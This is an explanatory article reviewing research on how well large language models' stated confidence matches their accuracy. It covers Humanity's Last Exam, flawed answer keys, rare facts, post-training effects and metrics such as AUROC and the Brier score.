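The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduced some of Scale AI's results in May 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.7.

How hard an exam is for a model doesn't determine how overconfident the model will be on it. The second-place model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost identical accuracy on the same questions, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points, respectively. Gemini's error would have been only about three points higher if it had given 100% confidence for every answer. This fits Dai and Wang's finding on another test that Gemini tends to write exactly 100. The second-place model's average confidence was probably no higher than about 70%. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both had about 20% accuracy, but their calibration errors were 72 and 34 points.

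Calibration errors on the leaderboard have fallen considerably since early 2025, but most of the drop may come from higher accuracy rather than better-adjusted confidence. The model now in first place has an accuracy 52 points higher than GPT-4o's and a calibration error 50 points lower. If accuracy rose that much while an overconfident model's stated confidence stayed the same, its calibration error would fall by about the same amount.

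### From school mathematics to the exam

In April 2025, o3's error was so much lower than its predecessors' that researchers at Scale AI investigated. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave four OpenAI models the exam and GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that nearly all current models can solve. The models are now old, but the design is still good because it compares the same models, with the same prompt, on a very easy test and a very hard one. The table adds *s*, the number of points confidence moves for each point of accuracy.

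| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | Confidence | HLE: accuracy | Confidence | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 8.0% | 93% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini (text questions only on HLE) | 96.2% | 100% | 13.4% | 96% | 0.05 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 18.1% | 77% | 0.28 |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 20.3% | 55% | 0.38 |

o1 lost 88 points of accuracy and only seven points of confidence. o3 responded much more, but it still shows the full hard-easy effect, with almost 13 points of underconfidence on GSM8K and 35 points of overconfidence on the exam.

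Han and colleagues then replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and left the answers alone:

| Model | Calibration error on HLE | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 34 | 36 |

Random confidence scores did much better than those of three of the four models. Random scores average 50%, which is closer than 93% to the share of correct answers on an exam where most answers are wrong. o3's scores did about as well as random ones and were spread almost as evenly over the scale. When o3's answers were grouped into ten bins by confidence, accuracy showed no clear tendency to rise with confidence.

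This is why a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognizing its wrong answers. o3 seems to have lowered its error partly by being less confident in all its answers, which doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. AUROC would have shown more directly than the curve whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but Han and colleagues don't report it.

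o3 wasn't blind to difficulty, though. Its average confidence was 29 points lower on the exam than on GSM8K, so its confidence did carry information about which test it was taking. What it seems to have lacked was much information about which of its exam answers were right.

The published errors are probably a little too low. o1's error of 83 points is smaller than the 85-point gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is impossible. The random baseline for o3 also looks low. For confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100% and unrelated to an accuracy of 20.3%, the error should be

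$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + (0.5 - 0.203)^2} \approx 0.41$$

or 41 points instead of 36. Leaving the most confident 4% to 8% of answers out of the calculation would produce shortfalls of about this size. I̶f the leaderboard uses the same calculation, its errors may be a few points low too. None of this changes the broad comparison between models, but o3's two-point lead over random numbers is too small to mean anything.

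A small change to the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers had noticed no obvious pattern in when o3 gave low confidence, so they asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer. On GSM8K, o3's average confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 points to 9, while its accuracy barely changed. o3 never wrote the requested explanation, but it stopped giving confidences below 50%, nearly all of which would have been too low on such an easy test.

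Han and colleagues report results for the new prompt only on GSM8K. On Humanity's Last Exam, where o3 was already overconfident, removing the low numbers could easily make calibration worse. An error of 24 or 9 points reflects both the model and the prompt, and a leaderboard that uses one prompt can't show how much of a model's score depends on that prompt.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some of the exam's official answers are wrong, which makes models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a share *w* of the answer key is wrong, regardless of the model's confidence. If its answers never match a wrong key, then among answers given with confidence *c*, the share marked right is

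$$c\,(1 - w)$$

and the apparent overconfidence is *wc*. With 20% of the key wrong, answers at 95% confidence would be marked right 76% of the time, a gap of 19 points. At 20% confidence the gap would be only four points. Wrong keys therefore do the most damage at the top of the calibration curve, and they hurt accurate models more than weak ones.

The filter makes such errors more common. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give wrong answers to 50 of them. If models solve 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those remain. All 50 questions with wrong answers also remain, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong answers therefore rises from 5% to 34% before any expert sees them. This made the reviewers' job harder, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they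 spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check accuracy in full.

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of its systems and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. These estimates cover only two subjects and shouldn't be applied to the whole exam, especially not to mathematics, where showing that an official answer is wrong doesn't depend on published findings.

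According to Wikipedia, the exam's team partly replicated the result and said it hoped to revise the questions continuously. It later launched HLE-Rolling, a version it updates with corrections and new questions. Scale Labs notes that the release of 17 September 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. A change in a model's calibration between the original exam and this version would therefore combine two opposing effects, since corrected answer keys reduce measured overconfidence and harder questions tend to increase it. The Scale Labs leaderboard overview from October 2026 lists another version, HLE-Diamond, with a top accuracy of 60.6%, but doesn't include calibration errors for it.

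### Calibration after repairing the exam

A separate repair, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the best measure of how much the answer keys matter. Experts checked every question, and several models attempted each one eight times as a further check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on the hardware can give slightly different numbers. In theory, the rate is the ratio of two identical probabilities, so the right answer is exactly 1. A model that answered 1 with 99% confidence would have counted as badly overconfident.

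Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The "repaired" columns include only questions whose wording or official answer changed. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Model | All questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Repaired questions: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
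| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

On the repaired questions, calibration error fell by roughly as many points as accuracy rose, as expected if the models kept giving similar answers with similar confidence and only the marking changed. Over all the questions, the repairs removed between 7 and 10 points of error. That is a noticeable share of GPT-5.2's 45 points, but most of the error remains. Some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong keys, so wrong keys could account for more of the error than the repairs removed.

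Errors in the answer key can't explain the early results. Even if 30% of the key were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its true accuracy would be about 33%, compared with an average confidence of around 90%.

All five models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. The filter would produce this result, since many of these questions may have passed it because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard. But models also helped to propose and check the repairs, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say, which would make both accuracy and calibration look too good. Some repairs also changed the question itself. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models they tested alongside the others, so it would be useful for a group with no model of its own to repeat the comparison.

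Zhai and colleagues also report a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or its answer key. On an exam filtered like this one, a very confident answer that is marked wrong is evidence against the answer key as well as the model.

### Expert questions that models did not filter

Overconfidence on expert questions doesn't depend on the filter Humanity's Last Exam used, which kept questions that models failed. GPQA did not select its questions this way, yet Xu and colleagues still found a calibration error of 48.5 points for GPT-4o on its chemistry questions, compared with 89 on Humanity's Last Exam. The two measures aren't the same, but much of the difference probably comes from accuracy, which was 32 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy was lower partly because of the filter and partly because of the format, since a guess on GPQA is right a quarter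 of the time.

*ConfidenceBench* shows that models can be overconfident even on questions that aren't academically advanced. Five of the fifteen models tested had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. A human tester got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost as good as the best models'. Severe overconfidence on spatial puzzles and word-lookup questions caused most of the miscalibration. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could know the answer to, where the uncertainty is as obvious as in LifeEval.

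## Facts about rarely mentioned people, places and things

A question about the birthplace of a little-known basketball player requires no reasoning. If the model didn't learn the answer in training, thinking longer won't help. The model can still name a city, because the question shows what kind of answer fits.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on rarely mentioned facts. Each piece of training text changes a model's weights a little, so a fact that appears only once or twice has little effect, and later text can overwrite it. If the model hasn't learned the specific answer, it does best in training by predicting a typical one.

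A model can give a typical answer without being overconfident. If 8% of players come from Chicago, a model that knows nothing else about a player could answer "Chicago" with 8% confidence and be calibrated. Rarity leads to overconfidence only when the model's confidence stays well above the chance that its guess is right. This can happen because its confidence doesn't fall enough when the subject is rare, or because it gives a high probability to a well-known wrong answer.

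### Popularity as a measure of difficulty

Researchers approximate how often a fact appeared in training by counting views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the languages the page is available in, or the statements about the subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

These counts measure how well known the subject is, but a famous film can have a little-known director. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) therefore also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. Of their three measures of popularity, this one correlated most strongly with accuracy when they held the other two constant.

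A subject's popularity affects some models more than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares 200 subjects with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 200 with 20 to 49 and 200 with 50 or more. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its claims that were right) rose from 37% to 48%, and its recall (the share of the known facts it produced) rose from 35% to 47%. Llama 4 Scout's precision changed little (46%, 43% and 43%), and its recall was about 9% in every group. With recall this low, Llama 4 Scout may mostly be leaving out facts it has low confidence in, which would keep its precision steady.

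### Whether confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Badhe and colleagues write that error rates rise linearly as knowledge becomes less popular, while confidence doesn't fall in proportion. They cite *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), but its experiments measure hallucination rates, not confidence.

The law in that paper also concerns something other than rarity. Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial text in which one kind of statement appeared *P* times as often as a similar, competing one. They then measured *R*, how often the model wrongly gave the common answer to the rarer question, relative to how often it gave that answer correctly. The results fitted

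$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where α and *P<sub>c</sub>* are constants. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 50:1 to 100:1. What matters is the ratio, so even a fairly common fact can lose out to a much more common one.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on confidence. It tests open models on 12,509 questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, which mostly covers better-known ones. The confidence score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table shows how often the tuned models were right when this score was at least 95%. The "expected" column applies the Bayes formula to the TriviaQA results, assuming that only accuracy changes between the two tests.

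| Model | Accuracy: TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Right at 95% or more: TriviaQA | PopQA, expected | PopQA, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 38.2% | 90.8% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 42.8% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 43.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% | 49.2% | 94.8% | 89.8% | 88.1% |

Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on PopQA, but the share of answers with at least 95% confidence was only 5 to 9 points lower, so by this measure confidence fell less than accuracy. These high-confidence answers were also right less often, by slightly more than the lower accuracy alone would predict.

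These figures need confirmation because the paper's main results list about 5,500 high-confidence answers for the tuned Mistral model, while the breakdown by test adds up to about 10,600. Errors in the answer key are a smaller concern here than on Humanity's Last Exam, because two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors and confirmed 98.6% as real mistakes.

In Chhikara's study, GPT-4o was much less accurate and much worse calibrated on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, which fits the same pattern. However, SimpleQA and PopQA differ from TriviaQA in more than the popularity of their subjects. A cleaner test would group similar questions by how popular their subjects are and report accuracy, confidence and AUROC for each group.

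Ni and colleagues come fairly close to this with questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The films were the best known and the players the least known. Average token-level confidence in wrong answers hardly fell, from 78% for films and songs to 74% for players. But the type of answer also changed, and the average for players covers only three of the six models, because the others got too few of those questions right.

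Their results also show that lower accuracy can worsen calibration without affecting ranking. In samples with very high or very low accuracy, the average ECE was 51.3 points and AUROC was 0.836. When they balanced these samples so that half of the answers were right, ECE was 35.6 points and AUROC was 0.839. A correction learned from graded answers of the same kind reduced the original ECE to 3.1 points, but corrections learned on a different dataset left an average of 13.7.

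### When a wrong answer is better known than the right one

A Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio" when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning. Bengio is well known in the field but isn't African. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of a common association ("machine learning") outweighing the rarer part of a question ("African").

Ni and colleagues report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but their evidence is mixed. Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and a figure near 50% shows no tendency. The pattern is clearest for birthplaces. GPT-3.5's typical wrong city had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace, and the model kept naming the same few cities. The reverse was true for films, where its typical wrong director had pages in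 five languages, compared with 21 for the true one.

Confidence seems to be more consistently related to how often the subject and answer are mentioned together than to fame. Among wrong answers about films and songs, all six models were more confident when more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject and the answer. For example, a model might confidently name a film's producer instead of its director. This correlation mostly disappeared for birthplaces, where few articles mention both the player and the city. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that popularity causes the confidence.

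*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, by Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger effect in multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1 using Wikipedia page views, and used the probability a model gave its chosen letter as its confidence. Across 22 open models, confidence averaged between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, but accuracy fell from 0.45 when that option scored 0.3 or less to 0.03 when it scored above 0.7.

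Much of that drop comes from the design of the test. Few of the right answers are famous, and in some versions the researchers made every wrong option more popular than the right one. If 7% of right answers are famous and each question has two famous wrong options, a model picking at random would be right about 3% of the time when it picked a famous option (0.07 / 2.07). An accuracy of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that the models favored famous options. Their confidence stayed flat as accuracy fell, so it didn't help identify wrong answers on this test, but the models had no information showing that the famous options were nearly always wrong.

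A better test keeps the question and right answer the same and changes only the wrong options. These are the accuracies on questions from MuSiQue, a set that requires combining several facts:

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular than the right answer | Less popular than the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
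| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The four smaller models were no less accurate when the wrong options were more popular, possibly because a world-famous name that doesn't fit the question is easy to rule out. Claude's and Gemini's accuracy fell by six or seven points, which suggests a real but modest effect. Abdallah and colleagues don't report confidence for those two models, so it's unclear whether their confidence fell too.

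The researchers argue that missing knowledge can't explain the errors. Five models first answered without options and got 1,529 questions right in total. With popular wrong options added, they got 52% of those questions right. But there is no result for these questions with ordinary wrong options, so the multiple-choice format may have caused much of the loss.

### Where the right answer ranks in a confident error

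When a model makes a confident error, it may have come close to giving the right answer or nowhere near it. Huang and colleagues examined 500 such errors from each of two models. For each error, they ranked every possible first token by probability and noted where the right answer's first token fell.

| Model | Test | Errors | Right token in top 5 | In top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
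| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 180 | 46% | 92% | 6 |
| | PopQA | 320 | 21% | 65% | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 190 | 56% | 94% | 5 |
| | PopQA | 310 | 28% | 81% | 16 |

The right answer was often among the leading alternatives for better-known facts but usually much further down for obscure ones, which fits the idea that the model never learned those facts well. The ranks may overstate what the models know, since many different names can begin with the same token.

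The right answer can also rank high and still have a very low probability. In Mistral's confident errors, the first token of the wrong answer was typically about 18,000 times as likely as the first token of the right one, so sampling more answers rarely helps. With ordinary random sampling, about 70% of repeated replies gave the same wrong answer and at most 7% gave the right one, so agreement among samples would be high for many of these errors.

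The low rank of the right answers doesn't show that post-training pushed them down, though Huang and colleagues call them "suppressed". In the base version of Mistral, the right token ranked first in 4.1% of confident errors, almost the same as the 3.8% in the tuned version.

### Confident errors on rare facts after post-training

Post-training seems to make confident errors more common. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and three successive versions from Tülu 3, an openly documented training project. The first stage trains on example replies, the second uses DPO (direct preference optimization) to train on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the third rewards answers that a program can check. The table covers all 22,267 questions.

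| Version | Right with at least 95% confidence | Wrong with at least 95% confidence | Share of these answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After example replies | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After checkable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, partly because the final version was confident about four times as often, including when it was right. Its confident answers were also wrong about three times as often. Their error rate rose from 4%, which is what one would expect from calibrated answers at 95% confidence or more, to 13%, which is far too high. All four versions gave answers of about three tokens, so longer replies can't explain the change.

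The Tülu results don't separate rare facts from common ones. For each of the four models compared earlier, confident errors increased by a larger factor on PopQA than on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 58 to 680 on PopQA and from 34 to 244 on TriviaQA. Confident errors were most frequent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors after tuning to changes in the weights rather than the chat format, but their results don't support this for every model. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors before tuning, 637 afterwards with the chat format and 108 afterwards with a plain prompt, so only 90 of the 619 additional errors remained without the chat format. For Mistral-7B, about half remained. The base models' prompts also included two worked examples, which the tuned models' plain prompts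 did not.

DPO could contribute because its loss keeps falling as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If Δ is how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two replies, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β a positive constant. Training can always reduce this loss by increasing Δ. That doesn't prove the model must become overconfident on other questions, but it gives a reason to limit Δ. Huang and colleagues tried this by adding a cap that is lower when the original model was less certain. After one pass through the training data, the cap reduced Mistral's confident errors by only 2.4% compared with ordinary DPO. After eight passes the reduction was 35.3%, mostly because ordinary DPO had become much worse.

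### Signs of rarity inside the model

Models do respond differently to rare names. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, measured the perplexity of the names of well-known and rare subjects, using six open models. For a name with *T* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *t*. A surprising name has a high perplexity. Rare names such as Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, generally had higher perplexity than names such as London and Google.

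This doesn't directly measure whether the model has learned any facts about the subject, and it uses different tokens from a confidence score. In a question about Güzel's birthplace, the unusual tokens are in the question, but token-level confidence is calculated from the answer. A model could assign his name a low probability and still assign "Istanbul" a high probability because it associates the name with Turkey.

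Ni and colleagues found that answers about better-known subjects tended to have higher token-level confidence for every model and dataset, after allowing for the popularity of the answer. But the correlations were weak, between 0.04 and 0.26.

Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B's internal activations to separate right from wrong answers among those the model gave with at least 95% confidence. In the middle and late layers, the classifiers had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81 for the base model and a version trained with DPO. On a similar task, the answer probabilities of Mistral's standard tuned version had an AUROC of only 0.66. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model's activations can contain signs of an error even when its answer probabilities are high.

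Models don't reliably report whether they know an answer. When Ni and colleagues asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, the replies matched the actual result 63% of the time. Predictions based on a cutoff for token-level confidence matched it 77% of the time. Adding the models' own estimates of how well known the people, places or things were raised this to 79%, while adding real counts from Wikipedia and Wikidata raised it to 84%.

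None of these studies tested why a rare name has so little effect on stated confidence. One likely reason is that standard training doesn't require a model's stated confidence to reflect how surprising the name was. A direct test would train a model to lower its stated confidence for unfamiliar names, then check whether this helps on new subjects or just makes it less confident about everyone with an unusual name.

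## Whether confidence still ranks errors on hard questions

To find out whether a model is still less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones on a hard test, researchers have to measure how confidence relates to correctness at each level of difficulty. Average confidence and calibration error can't show this.

### An intercept and a slope for each difficulty level

One such measurement is a logistic regression. For the questions at a single difficulty level, it predicts the log-odds of a right answer from the log-odds of the confidence *c*:

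$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \alpha + \beta\left(\log\frac{c}{1-c} - \log\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)$$

The intercept α is the log-odds of a right answer at 90% confidence. The slope β is how fast those log-odds rise with the log-odds of confidence. A calibrated model has an α of log 9, or about 2.2, and a β of 1. On hard questions, a lower α means the calibration curve has dropped, while a smaller β means the same difference in confidence carries less information about which answers are right.

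The table applies this to the hypothetical model that states either 95% or 70% confidence and gets 90% of an easy test right but only 50% of a hard one. The last column adds a model that uses the two numbers equally often on the hard test, but regardless of which answers are right. The last three rows come from the Brier score.

| | Easy test | Hard test, ranking kept | Hard test, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
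| Right at 95% confidence | 95% | 68% | 50% |
| Right at 70% confidence | 70% | 21% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 35.6 points | 35.6 points |
| ECE | 0 | 35.6 points | 35.6 points |
| Intercept α | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope β | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.138 | 0.141 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On the hard test, both models have the same overconfidence, ECE and intercept. For the model whose confidence still ranks errors, the intercept falls by 2.2, exactly the amount expected from Bayes' formula given the lower accuracy. The other model's slope shows that its confidence no longer helps find errors.

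Subtracting the log-odds of 90% keeps α from describing answers at 50% confidence, which models rarely state. Without the subtraction, the model that lost its ranking would have an α of 0 on both the easy and hard tests, which would hide the drop in its curve. A confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with something like 99.5%. For a model that often writes 100, the choice of replacement can change the slope considerably.

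A flatter slope doesn't always mean a lower AUROC. Suppose the log-odds of confidence follow one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, both with standard deviation σ. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β and σ both equal to 1, AUROC is 0.76. Halving β lowers it to 0.64, but if σ doubles at the same time, AUROC stays at 0.76. In that case the model has only stretched its scale, and its ranking is as good as before. A flatter slope is therefore evidence of lost information only if AUROC has fallen too.

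### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes the two faults, but a formula from 1973 separates them. For bins *k* with mean confidence *f<sub>k</sub>* and accuracy *o<sub>k</sub>*, and an overall accuracy of *o*,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

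Reliability is the squared RMS calibration error, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is largest when a model gets half the questions right. The formula is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.

The ten invented answers used earlier to explain calibration error have a reliability of 0.054, a resolution of 0.015 and an uncertainty of 0.24, which give a Brier score of 0.279. Most of that score comes from the difficulty of the questions. Resolution lowers it only slightly, because confidence barely separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

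Resolution is a poor measure for comparing easy and hard tests. In the table above, resolution rises from 0.010 to 0.053 for the model that keeps its ranking, although the model's AUROC doesn't change. This happens because accuracy can differ much more between levels of confidence when a model gets 50% of questions right than when it gets 90% right.

### How a mixed test can hide a failure

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, all at 90% confidence, and gets 90 right. It then answers 100 hard ones, all at 70% confidence, and gets 30 right. Within each group every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. Putting the groups together gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs:

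| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy group | Hard group | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Easy group | Easy group | 900 | 450 |
| Hard group | Hard group | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Hard group | Easy group | 300 | 0 |

The total is 7,800 points, so AUROC is 7,800 / 9,600, or about 0.81. That would normally count as good ranking, but here it comes entirely from the difference in confidence between groups. Someone who asks this model only hard questions could not use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Counting only pairs from the same group gives 1,500 points out of 3,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.5.

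Published AUROCs can partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting errors on a small subset of its tasks and found AUROCs as high as 0.89. But average accuracy on those tasks ranged from 4%, for pronouncing Japanese characters drawn in text symbols, to 89%, for questions about causes. Going by the number of questions and the average accuracy on each task, a score that only identified which task a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.79. Much of the 0.89 could therefore come from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

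### How many questions AUROC needs

AUROC is also an imprecise measure on small tests. Hanley and McNeil published a common approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of *A*, with *n<sub>R</sub>* right and *n<sub>W</sub>* wrong answers,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

where *Q*<sub>1</sub> = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*).

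A model that gets 8 of the 30 problems on an AIME exam right and has an AUROC of 0.75 has a *Q*<sub>1</sub> of 0.600 and a *Q*<sub>2</sub> of 0.643, so the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.11. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.97, almost perfect. AUROCs from two exams of this size would need to be about 0.31 apart for the difference to be clearly more than luck. At the same accuracy, a fall of 0.05 would equal two standard errors only with about 1,200 questions at each level of difficulty.

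AUROC estimates are imprecise when either correct or wrong answers are rare, so they are unreliable on tests that a model finds very easy as well as on very hard ones. Sampling several answers to each question reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but not the noise from having too few questions.

### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

Del and colleagues measured AUROC for three open reasoning models, with ten answers to each question. The table gives averages over the models for six of their 17 tests, from easiest to hardest. Accuracy is for single answers. The last column uses the average of two measures, the agreement between two answers and their stated confidence.

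| Test | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC: stated confidence, one answer | Agreement of eight | Both signals, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.1% | 0.687 | 0.707 | 0.777 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 93.5% | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.855 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 81.3% | 0.664 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| MMLU-Pro health | 818 | 73.2% | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.762 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 969 | 70.9% | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.865 |
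| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 64.7% | 0.746 | 0.754 | 0.803 |

Stated confidence doesn't get steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as accuracy falls. Engineering was among the hardest subjects but had one of the best AUROCs. Across the study's eight science and technology tests, the correlation between average accuracy and the AUROC of stated confidence is only about −0.14. The tests also differ in subject, which could hide a real effect of difficulty.

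Agreement had an AUROC of 0.900 on the AIME but only 0.707 on GSM8K, a much easier test. Taking the most common of eight answers raised accuracy from 81.3% to 86.8% on the AIME but only from 94.1% to 94.8% on GSM8K, which suggests that the models' errors varied between attempts on the AIME and were mostly repeated on GSM8K. Varied errors lower agreement, which makes them easier to detect. Some of the repeated errors on GSM8K may be mistakes in the answer key. How well agreement ranks errors therefore seems to depend less on how hard a question is than on whether the model makes the same mistake every time.

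The average AUROC for stated confidence on the AIME combines very different results, with 0.853 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, 0.576 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.563 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is unreliable because the model got 95.8% right, making only two or three errors on 60 problems. DeepSeek's figure comes from about 20 errors. The paper's margins of error cover only the randomness of repeated answers to the same questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. The prompt, which asked the models to reflect on how certain they were, also lowered these results. A plainer request worked substantially better on the AIME.

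Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers helped in every group of subjects. Using both signals with two answers raised the average AUROC from 0.713 to 0.842 in mathematics, from 0.738 to 0.802 in other science subjects and from 0.685 to 0.749 in the humanities, compared with the stated confidence of a single answer. This was also better than using either signal alone with eight answers. Two answers either agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break.

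Stated confidence performed worst in law, and using more answers hardly helped. With eight answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.594, compared with 0.668 for agreement among the answers.

### Estimators trained on easier questions

If a model's own confidence ranks its answers poorly, a separate program can learn to predict which answers are right. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained more than ten kinds of predictor on answers from six open reasoning models. The training questions came from ten sets, including GSM8K, and the test questions came from six other, mostly harder sets, including MATH and collections of medical, legal and financial questions. The benchmark contains 347,496 solutions.

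| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 27.9 points |
| Classifier on the model's activations, applied step by step | 0.598 | 19.7 points |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.639 | 17.8 points |
| Text classifier that reads the whole solution | 0.672 | 16.0 points |
| The same, with a layer for the steps of the solution | 0.670 | 14.8 points |

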